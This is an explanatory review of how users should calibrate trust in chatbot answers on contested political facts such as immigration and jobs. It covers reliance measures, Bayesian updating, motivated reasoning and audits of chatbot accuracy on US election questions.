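# Calibrating user trust in AI answers on contested political facts

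## Trust, reliance and contested political facts

Many people now use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look up political information, including whether a disputed claim is true. A user's trust in these answers is calibrated when they believe the right ones and doubt the wrong ones. Calibration matters most for contested political facts, which are factual claims that divide people along political lines, whether or not the evidence settles them.

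A voter in the United States might ask a chatbot whether immigration takes jobs from citizens. President Donald Trump had declared that all net job creation since he took office went to American-born citizens, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that economists on both the left and the right had seen no evidence of American-born workers gaining jobs by the millions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a voter, the West Virginia graphic designer Adam Johnson, who spent hours discussing his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. When he raised immigration, the reply summarised one Senate candidate's record on border enforcement and noted that less detailed material was available on the other candidate.

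A user must decide whether to believe such an answer and whether to check it first, usually without knowing the truth. Unlike a search engine, which returns a list of sources to compare, a chatbot returns a single fluent answer, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* points out. Comparing sources is therefore extra work that the user must choose to do.

### Three kinds of contested claim

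The question about jobs contains several claims, and a good answer to one would be a poor answer to another.

The strictest form of the claim is that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for a citizen. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) put almost exactly that statement to Americans as one of six economic misconceptions, meaning beliefs at odds with the consensus among academic economists. The number of jobs in an economy is not fixed, because immigrants spend money and firms that hire them often need other workers too. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research in 2016 and found little evidence that immigration significantly affects the overall employment of native-born workers (*New Report Assesses the Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration*).

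Some politically contested claims are settled, even though many people believe the opposite. On these, a good answer states the finding plainly, gives the main evidence and does not present the two positions as equally well supported. It also corrects false premises, as when a user asks why each immigrant who gets a job takes one from a citizen. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested chatbot models on loaded political questions like this, giving two points for rejecting the false premise, one for an imprecise reply and none for going along with it. Ideally, the user then moves towards the finding, even when it embarrasses their own party.

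Whether immigration costs particular groups of workers is less settled. The National Academies found that any losses most likely fall on earlier immigrants and on native-born workers who did not finish high school, and that native-born teenagers work fewer hours. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, cites the same review in *A Compendium of Recent Academic Work Showing Negative Impacts of Immigration* as showing that immigration is costly to certain groups of Americans. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, in *Economic research shows immigration is good for U.S. workers*, stresses that immigrants often do work that complements native-born workers' jobs and so supports their employment. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different workers. How large the losses are and who bears them remain open questions.

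An even newer question is whether removing immigrants opens up jobs for citizens. Chloe East and Elizabeth Cox of the University of Colorado Boulder studied the recent surge in immigration enforcement. At least 1.2 million foreign-born workers left the labour force during the surge, according to Fortune (2026). East and Cox found no evidence that US-born workers had benefited, and some sign that their job opportunities had shrunk. Axios' *ICE activity hurts some U.S.-born workers, study finds* (2026) called the study the first of its kind at national level and quoted a White House spokesperson who said there were plenty of Americans ready to grow the workforce.

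A good answer to an open question gives the range of findings, identifies those that rest on a single recent study, and does not give a verdict. The user should end up no more confident than the research warrants. An answer can fail at this even if every sentence in it is true. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a user's existing leaning, making the user more confident without teaching them much.

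Other claims mix fact and value. "Immigration is bad for American workers" combines a claim about employment and wages with a judgement about whose losses count and how to weigh them against economic growth. A good answer separates the two. It states the facts with as much confidence as the evidence supports, then explains the value choice and the reasons people give for choosing differently. The user can then rely on the answer for the facts and make the judgement themselves. ChatGPT came close to this in Johnson's session when it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose but declined to tell him how to vote.

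OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has written rules for such cases in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes it as calling for both factual accuracy and fair representation of significant viewpoints from reliable sources. These aims fit together well when a claim is mixed but can conflict when it is settled, because a politically significant viewpoint may be wrong. OpenAI's account of its bias testing, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, describes political requests as ranging from concrete factual questions to open-ended discussions of values.

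Researchers disagree about which political claims can be treated as matters of fact. In a British trial, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*) classed the statement that high immigration makes it harder for native-born people to find work as a private political belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison treated a stricter version of the same idea as a factual error. The British researchers drew their true statements from reports by think tanks of varied political orientation, which helps with balance, but one of those statements, that the Arctic is expected to be ice-free by 2030, is a forecast. Any figure for how often people are right about politics depends on an answer key like this, which can itself be disputed.

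### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude that an answer, or the system that produced it, is dependable. Researchers usually measure it by asking users. Reliance is what the user does or believes because of the answer, and researchers measure it from behaviour or changes in belief. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-advised decisions and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. A user may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust it and use it anyway. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people rely on systems for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time.

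Some definitions combine trust and reliance. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), an IBM-associated catalogue of AI risks, describes reliance as how much a person trusts, and potentially acts on, a model's output. That definition is hard to apply to someone who trusts chatbots little but relies on them heavily, such as a voter who tells a pollster that chatbots are untrustworthy and then fills in her ballot from ChatGPT's comparison of the candidates.

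Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Earlier automation researchers called much the same failures "misuse" and "disuse". Underreliance becomes blanket dismissal when a user rejects a system's answers regardless of their quality. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related pattern, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether, for example because they remember its past errors. In politics, users could react similarly if they suspect that the system favours the other party.

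Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Agreement alone does not show reliance. A voter who already thought that immigration has little effect on overall employment may agree with a chatbot that says so without having relied on it. For this reason, in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. Most took their tasks from education, business or leisure, where participants seldom have a political stake in the outcome. Unlike answers in simpler tasks, political answers can also be partly correct or partly a matter of opinion, so a sensible reader may not be able to simply accept or reject them.

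### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 80 right. Real error rates vary with the system and the question. In this example, a user who rejects an answer believes the opposite, so rejecting a wrong answer leaves them with a correct belief.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct beliefs (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
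| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Accepts selectively | 70 | 8 | 82 |
| Accepts 78 at random | about 62 | about 16 | about 67 |

The selective user accepts 78 answers, fewer than the user who accepts everything, but still ends with the most correct beliefs. She gets 70 from right answers she accepted and 12 from wrong answers she rejected. The user who accepts 78 answers at random relies on the chatbot just as often but ends up with about 15 fewer correct beliefs, because she accepts more wrong answers and rejects more right ones.

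Higher trust helps users who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Because the chatbot is right 80% of the time and wrong 20%, each additional answer such a user accepts adds 0.6 of a correct belief on average. Accepting everything is therefore their best option, and it gives them 80 correct beliefs out of 100. To exceed 80, a user has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. The selective user does this narrowly, rejecting 12 wrong answers and 10 right ones. If she had rejected 15 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones, she would have finished with 77 and would have done better to accept everything. Improving on the chatbot's accuracy also becomes harder as systems improve. When a chatbot gets 95 answers right, only five are wrong, and a sceptical user can easily reject more than five right ones.

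If the selective user trusted the chatbot completely, she would accept ten more right answers and twelve more wrong ones, for a net loss of two correct beliefs. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that, in general, users with high trust will accept more incorrect recommendations and users with low trust will discard more correct ones. If that is right, a design that only raises trust will lead users to reject fewer correct answers but accept more incorrect ones.

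A design that only lowers overall trust does not by itself show users which answers are wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) notes that ChatGPT carries a general disclaimer, independent of the model's responses, asking users to check important facts. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, an identical notice on all 100 cannot help users identify those 20 unless it prompts them to check.

The example leaves out degrees of belief. People can suspend judgement or become slightly more doubtful, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much their confidence should change.

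### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly. The model generates its reply piece by piece, based on the question and the text so far. Without web search, its facts come only from patterns learned in training, which may be out of date. The same process produces both true and false statements. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that fabricated content often appears in the same fluent and confident language as everything else, which makes errors hard to detect.

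Rewording a question can change an AI model's answer. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on political disputes, including those over Kashmir and the Kuril Islands, and found that every model changed its stance at least once when questions were simply paraphrased. Mistral's model reversed its stance in 11 cases. Two voters who ask about the same dispute in different words may therefore get different answers, and neither would have any reason to notice.

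With web search, the software sends a query to a search engine and places text from the results alongside the user's question. The model then writes its reply from both, usually with links. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. The text can also come from sources other than the open web. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, for example, built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide for California's 2024 ballot measures. Retrieval supplies current information and gives the user something to check, though the system may still choose a poor source or misreport a good one. NPR reports that AI companies do not disclose how their products choose sources. Some of the experimental evidence also predates the widespread use of web search in chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the newer chatbots that can consult the internet.

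### Random assignment and preregistration

People who choose to ask chatbots about politics differ from people who do not, perhaps in age, education or interest in the news, so if chatbot users know more, the chatbot may not be the reason. Random assignment addresses this problem by making the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, is an effect of the assignment. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help, and tested what they learned about crime rates and vaccine safety. The choice of comparison also matters. Ash and colleagues compared BallotBot with a traditional digital voter guide, which is a much stricter test of a chatbot than a comparison with no help.

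Randomisation has a limit that is particular to conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomly assigning people to a chatbot identifies the effect of being assigned to it, but that attributing this effect to what the chatbot wrote requires further assumptions. In the paper's example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot. They would write different things and receive different replies, so the content of each conversation depends partly on the person, not only on chance.

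A study with many outcomes and subgroups will often contain a striking result by luck, and researchers who look at the data first can present that result as the one they were looking for. Preregistration guards against this by putting hypotheses and planned analyses on record before the researchers see the results. DiGiuseppe and Robison stated in advance that the stronger of their two warnings about ChatGPT's political bias would make ChatGPT less persuasive. They also planned to include additional control variables but later left them out because they added little precision. They reported the change, which readers could check against the original plan.

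Neither safeguard ensures that a study measures appropriate reliance. To measure it, a study must include wrong answers as well as right ones. If the chatbot is almost always right, discerning and credulous users both accept nearly everything, so their responses look the same.

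## How far a user should move and how it is measured

When a chatbot calls a disputed claim true, a user who trusts it at all should become more confident in the claim. How much more depends on how likely she thought the claim was beforehand and how often the chatbot calls false claims of that kind true. Bayes' rule combines the two into an exact figure, which researchers can compare with how much people's confidence actually changes.

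### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a user thinks a claim 40% likely, the odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 2 to 3. Bayes' rule then reads:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. For an answer of "true", it is the share of true claims that the system calls true, divided by the share of false claims that it calls true.

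Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, on true and false claims alike. It calls 80% of true claims true and also calls 20% of false claims true, so when it says a claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. The user's odds rise from 2/3 to 8/3, and her belief should go from 40% to about 73%. If the system is right only 60% of the time, the ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, and her belief should rise to 50%. A system that is right half the time has a ratio of 1 and should not move her.

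The same answer should move people by different amounts depending on where they start. A likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies a person's odds by four, so someone at 10% should go to about 31%, a gain of 21 percentage points, while someone at 90% should go to about 97%, a gain of only 7. Comparisons of how far Democrats and Republicans move therefore have to account for where each group started.

The calculation also assumes that the answer is new evidence. If the user's 40% came from a news article and the chatbot drew its answer from the same article, she should move less than the formula implies, to avoid counting the article twice. Agreement among several chatbots raises the same problem.

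### When the user suspects bias

Now suppose the claim favours one party and the user thinks the chatbot favours that party too. She believes it answers "true" for 80% of true claims of this kind, but also for 70% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14, so her belief in the claim should rise from 40% to about 43%.

Given what she believes about the source, 43% is the right answer, because people can rationally discount a source they think is biased. An observer who expected her to reach 73% might still accuse her of ignoring the evidence.

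If the same chatbot calls the claim false, against its supposed leaning, she should give the answer more weight. She expects it to say "false" to 20% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a ratio of 2/3, so her confidence in the claim should fall from 40% to about 31%. That nine-point fall compares with a rise of three points for the answer she expected. A user who rationally suspects bias therefore moves more when an answer goes against that bias. Her suspicion does not justify blanket dismissal, in which she stays at 40% whatever the chatbot answers.

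Her belief about the bias then needs testing. An auditor can give the chatbot many false claims of this kind and count how often it calls them true. If the rate is 20%, she has reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief, and learning the true rate should change her response. If the rate is close to 70%, the users who went to 73% moved much too far. The chatbot's overall accuracy is not enough to test her belief, because a chatbot that is right on 80% of all questions could still make most of its errors in one party's favour.

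### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses it together with a switch rate, which counts only cases where the person and the system disagreed to begin with:

agreement rate = final answers that match the system's ÷ all final answers

switch rate = answers changed to match the system's ÷ answers that first differed from it

Neither takes account of whether the system was right. A user who copies every error scores 100% on both.

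Discernment does take account of the truth:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

A user who rates true claims 70% likely and false ones 40% has a discernment of 30 points, and so does a more credulous user who rates them 90% and 60%. It therefore helps to see both averages as well as the difference. With political claims, it also helps to calculate discernment separately for claims that suit the user's party and claims that do not, because a single average could hide that a user judges well only when the truth suits their party.

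*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios for measuring reliance on particular answers. Both require the person to answer before seeing the advice.

relative AI reliance = times the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ times a wrong first answer met right advice

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times a right first answer met wrong advice

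A perfect score is 100% on both measures. A person who accepts every AI answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a person who rejects every answer scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the AI confirms the person's first answer, because agreement alone does not show that the person relied on the AI.

An experiment measured relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it, too close to count as a change. Average trust was almost the same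 in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust survey alone would have missed the difference in AI reliance.

A single score that combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations increased adherence to right and wrong advice by statistically similar amounts. Such a score can rise simply because people follow the AI more, if the AI is right more often than wrong.

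Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis review competing schemes that give the same behaviour different names. When a person and an AI both start out wrong and the person ends up right, one scheme counts this as appropriate reliance and another as "beneficial under-reliance", while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. Two studies of "appropriate reliance" may therefore not be comparable.

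### How trust can rise while discernment falls

In an invented example, a chatbot says "true" to 80% of true claims and 70% of false ones. Before consulting it, users on average rate true claims 60% likely to be true and false claims 40%. On the same scale, an answer of "true" counts as 100% and "false" as 0%. One group reads plainly worded answers and moves its ratings a fifth of the way towards them. Another group reads the same answers in a warmer, more assured tone, trusts them more and moves three fifths of the way.

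| | Before | Plain answers | Assured answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | – | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Belief in true claims | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| Belief in false claims | 40% | 46% | 58% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 18 points | 14 points |

The assured tone raises trust by more than a point and increases belief in true claims, but it increases belief in false claims more, and discernment falls. A developer who looked only at the rows for trust and belief in true claims would wrongly conclude that the new tone works.

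This happens because the chatbot is worse than its users at separating these true claims from false ones. It labels 80% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones as true, a gap of 10 points, while the gap in users' own beliefs is 20. The more users defer to the chatbot, the closer their gap comes to 10. If the chatbot had labeled 80% of true claims but only 20% of false ones as true, the same increase in deference would have raised discernment from 28 points to 44. Whether extra trust helps therefore depends on how well the chatbot performs on that kind of claim.

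Self-reports are also a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they trusted and intended to rely on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying more. A drop in reported reliance may therefore mean that users have started checking the evidence, which designers often want.

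### A benchmark for the best possible user

Even a perfectly rational user will accept some wrong answers. If an answer is 90% likely to be right, she should accept it, and one time in ten she will be wrong. The usual ideal of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice ignores this. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticise that ideal for two other reasons. It doesn't separate the difficulty of judging how likely the AI is to be right in general from the difficulty of deciding well whether to follow it in a particular case. It also treats every mistake alike, whether the AI was much more likely to be right than the person or only slightly. Their framework instead compares people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how it relates to the truth.

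Their framework starts with the reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. It then uses these four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following one's own first answer.
- The benchmark is the score of a rational user who chooses case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level.
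- The last is the person's actual score.

The gap between benchmark and baseline is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose a user and a chatbot disagree on 100 true-or-false claims. The chatbot links to official statistics on 60 of them and is right on 90% of those. It gives no source on the other 40 and is right on 30% of those. A user who always follows the chatbot gets 54 + 12 = 66 correct answers, which is the baseline. A rational user follows it only when it links to statistics and keeps their own answer on the other 40 claims, where they are right 70% of the time, for a total of 54 + 28 = 82.

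An actual user follows the chatbot on 40 of the claims with statistics and 10 of those without. She ends with 62 correct answers, fewer than if she had followed it every time. She sides with it in half the disagreements, and the best possible score at that level is 74. Her reliance loss is (82 − 74) ÷ 16, or 0.5, and her discrimination loss is (74 − 62) ÷ 16, or 0.75. She would gain from trusting the chatbot more often, but she would gain more from noticing which answers come with statistics. Even the rational user scores only 82% on each of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, so the best achievable score can be well below 100%.

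The two losses need different remedies. A person who misjudges how accurate the AI is in general may benefit from seeing its accuracy rate. Someone who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones needs information about the particular case. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did side with the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from siding with it on the wrong questions.

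Guo and colleagues reanalysed experiments on law school questions, fake hotel reviews and the risk that a defendant would be re-arrested, all of which have recorded right answers. Applying the framework to contested political facts takes some care, because people may dispute the right answers and therefore the benchmark based on them.

### Do partisans follow the evidence or defend their side?

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to process information in favour of a conclusion one wants to reach. In the Cultural Cognition Project's Bayesian description of its political form, a person's political outlook determines the likelihood ratio they give to new evidence. A partisan who dislikes a claim might treat an answer that warrants a ratio of 4 as if it warranted 1.14, and end at 43%. The user who honestly suspected bias also ended at 43%. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or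 Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, argue that this resemblance is why the debate has been so hard to resolve.

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) tested whether corrections backfire, meaning that they make people more convinced of the false claim. Its five experiments covered more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, many chosen because backfire seemed likely, and none of the corrections produced it. In a 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, however, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. In Bayesian terms, these readers acted as if the correction had a likelihood ratio on the wrong side of 1.

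Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, reached a similar conclusion from a series of randomised trials. People on both sides moved in the direction of the information by roughly similar amounts, and backfire was rare to non-existent. Coppock gives an example in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data*. Evidence that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate can make both supporters and opponents more favourable to the policy, even though they still disagree about it.

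This is strong evidence against backfire as a common response, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias, in which partisans move in the right direction but not far enough. Wood and Porter saw something like this. They told Poynter (2016) that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. They also said they did not want to dismiss decades of research on motivated reasoning.

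To detect the milder bias, researchers need to know how far people should have moved. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) point out that it may be rational to discard information far from one's existing belief, since it is more likely to be wrong. They compared how people updated on information presented as fact and on information presented as hypothetical, which gives people less reason to defend their beliefs. According to Little and Nunnari, people moved less when the information was real, particularly when it was unfavourable to them.

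Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed messages that should not change a rational person's view of whether their source is truthful. About 1,000 Americans estimated figures on politicised topics such as crime, immigration and racial discrimination, choosing each number so that they thought the truth was equally likely to lie above or below it. They then received a message that the truth was higher, or that it was lower, from a source that was either always right or always wrong. Because they had just judged "higher" and "lower" equally likely, neither message was evidence about which source had sent it. Even so, participants rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The bias appeared on eight of nine politicised topics, and a preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main findings.

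Thaler's messages are unlike anything a voter would normally read. Little and Nunnari wanted a test that worked with ordinary political information, so they varied the order in which people saw it. A rational person should reach the same conclusion whichever piece comes first, but a motivated person who learns early that her party backs a ballot measure may dismiss the arguments against it. In their first experiment, participants saw real party endorsements either before or after arguments about the measure, and the order made no difference. In the second, participants had to argue for or against a measure. When they learned their side after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for it. When they knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%.

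Neither experiment involved AI, but if that pattern carries over to chatbots, users may weigh an answer more fairly when they are looking up a fact than when they are trying to win an argument with the chatbot.

Other evidence suggests limits to the bias. *Bayesian or biased?* tested the idea that clever people are better at rationalising the political beliefs they want to hold. It found instead that more analytic thinkers tended to end up closer to an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied Partygate, the scandal over gatherings in British government buildings during the Covid lockdowns. After a video of it came out unexpectedly during a national survey, even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower. Onishi argues that partisans have less room for motivated reasoning when both the evidence and the responsibility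 are clear.

On balance, partisans do respond to evidence, with a moderate bias in which sources they believe. A user who considers a chatbot unfair may therefore honestly suspect it of bias, or may be motivated by dislike of its answers. To tell which, a study could ask users beforehand how often they expect the chatbot to call true and false claims true, then record their beliefs before and after each answer. A user with an honest suspicion should discount answers by about as much as those expectations imply, and should discount them less after seeing an audit that shows the chatbot is fair. A motivated user would keep resisting unwelcome answers, even from a source she had rated as reliable. Experimenters can also change the suspicion directly, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did with their warnings about ChatGPT's political bias.

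### Updating on an AI of unknown accuracy

People also depart from Bayes' rule when they have no side to defend. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 US residents did a non-political task, judging ages from photographs. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI's advice is produced, which users of real systems rarely know.

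Participants saw 160 faces, half of them belonging to people who were over 21 when photographed. For each face, participants used a slider to report how likely the person was to be over 21. An "AI Assistant" then told them that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and they could adjust the slider. A $6 bonus rewarded accurate probabilities both before and after the advice. The experiment produced 60,252 usable pairs of beliefs.

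About half of the participants learned nothing about the AI's accuracy. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time and correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. These rates are enough to apply Bayes' rule if we assume that, within each age group, the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's own impression of the face. The table compares the results with the average responses across both groups of participants. The middle rows are approximate.

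| Belief that the person is over 21 | AI's advice | Belief under Bayes' rule | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | about 7% | 31.8% |
| about 45% | Over 21 | about 69% | about 53% |
| about 70% | Over 21 | about 87% | about 70% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | about 91% | 77.6% |

Participants moved too far when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, and too little when they were unsure. They barely moved when it confirmed what they already thought. Bayes' rule implies almost the reverse, with small changes near certainty and the largest changes when people are unsure.

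A simple rule fits the averages better. If the advice agrees with a person's belief, she keeps that belief, and otherwise she moves it part of the way towards 50%. This rule captured about 91% of the predictable variation in the pooled data, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule. However, when Kovach and colleagues sorted participants between the flexible Bayesian model and a more adaptable form of the simple rule, they estimated that the Bayesian model fitted about a third of them better.

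Participants did not change their belief in 78.6% of cases, and 32 of them never did so in 160 rounds. The large average shift from 2.5% to 31.8% could therefore combine many people who did not change their minds with some who changed them completely. Being contradicted may have led some of them to look at the photograph again, since they typically took about four seconds to make their first judgement.

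This inertia made participants less accurate than they could have been. If a belief above 50% counts as a judgement of "over 21", they were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Someone who followed the AI every time would have done better than 91% of participants.

Telling people the AI's accuracy rates made little difference. Participants who had seen the rates later estimated its overall accuracy at 68%, compared with 67% among those who had not, and the two groups updated in much the same way. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know how reliable the AI is in the particular case, or how its information overlaps with their own.

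Unlike this one-line advice, a chatbot's answer about immigration gives reasons, and the user may care which answer is correct. The experiment still matters for political studies because it shows that people's beliefs can depart from Bayes' rule even without partisanship. A study of political claims therefore needs to include neutral claims for comparison, as Thaler's did, to show how much of the departure is due to politics.

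## Audits of how accurate and even-handed the answers are

Whether a user should have accepted an answer depends on how often answers of that kind are correct. Without that rate, an experimenter cannot use Bayes' rule to tell whether the user's belief changed too little or too much.

Auditors estimate how often AI systems fail by asking them a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers. Published failure rates for answers about US elections in 2026 range from 0% to 90%.

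### Voting procedures

Questions about how to vote are the easiest political questions to score because they have official answers. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six systems in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions for each of ten US states and asked them in English and Spanish, producing 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, they first compiled full reference answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible errors and omissions, and seven analysts then scored the answers by hand.

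In English, 71% of answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were right on the main point but left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's Muse Spark fell between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers dropped to 55%, mainly because the answers omitted more, and the share that were outdated or wrong rose to 18%.

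Some errors could keep a voter's ballot from being counted. In 2026 Arizona gave voters five calendar days after Election Day, until Sunday 8 November, to fix a ballot signature that officials could not match. Every system except Gemini gave an older deadline of five business days, which would have ended on Tuesday 10 November. A voter who checked one chatbot against another could easily have found that both gave the outdated deadline.

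Accuracy also depended on how directly a question asked about the relevant rule. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can count a ballot without it by checking the signature. Ten of 12 answers mentioned the signature check when de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, but only 4 of 36 did when they asked broader questions about voting by mail.

These rates probably overstate the problem nationally, because the auditors chose states partly for their recent rule changes and litigation. They also asked each question only once and tested five of the six systems through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have. Some of those safeguards are newer than the audit. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in October that ChatGPT now draws on voting information that the nonprofit Democracy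 Works compiles with election officials.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a checkable error. In early 2026, the testers found no errors in 402 responses. However, the two rounds used different questions and states, and at least 79 of the 402 responses were only lists of links, which make no statements that could be wrong. Google began answering election questions this way partway through the second round. Many error-free answers were also incomplete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about governors' races.

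AI systems do worse when a task has many parts. The Washington Post reviewed 3,000 AI-written voter guides in October 2026. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they were correct about 41% of the time overall. One guide for a Missouri voter included a Senate seat not up for election.

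### Disputed political claims

The five leading questions for each state contained false or misleading claims about topics such as noncitizen voting and the security of voting machines. The six systems refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. Most of the other answers hedged. Muse Spark hedged on 22% of these questions and Gemini on 18%. A language model scored the answers, and analysts who checked a 5% sample judged the scoring at least 92% accurate.

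De la Fuente and colleagues call these results a best case because journalists had already examined most of the claims at length. The systems did better on specific allegations of past fraud than on vaguer worries. Only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. It isn't clear that the others were wrong to hedge, since a flat denial could mislead too. State officials ordered a rerun of a 2018 congressional race there after an operative's team illegally handled absentee ballots.

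It is harder to judge a claim without any hint of the answer. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, had 15 models predict the verdicts of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The test used more than 6,000 claims from an 18-year period, and the models had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored each label with a measure called F1:

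F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the label "False", precision is the share of claims the model rates "False" that PolitiFact also rates "False", and recall is the share of claims PolitiFact rates "False" that the model also rates "False". The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average F1 across the six labels. A perfect macro F1 is 1, and random guessing scores at most about 0.17.

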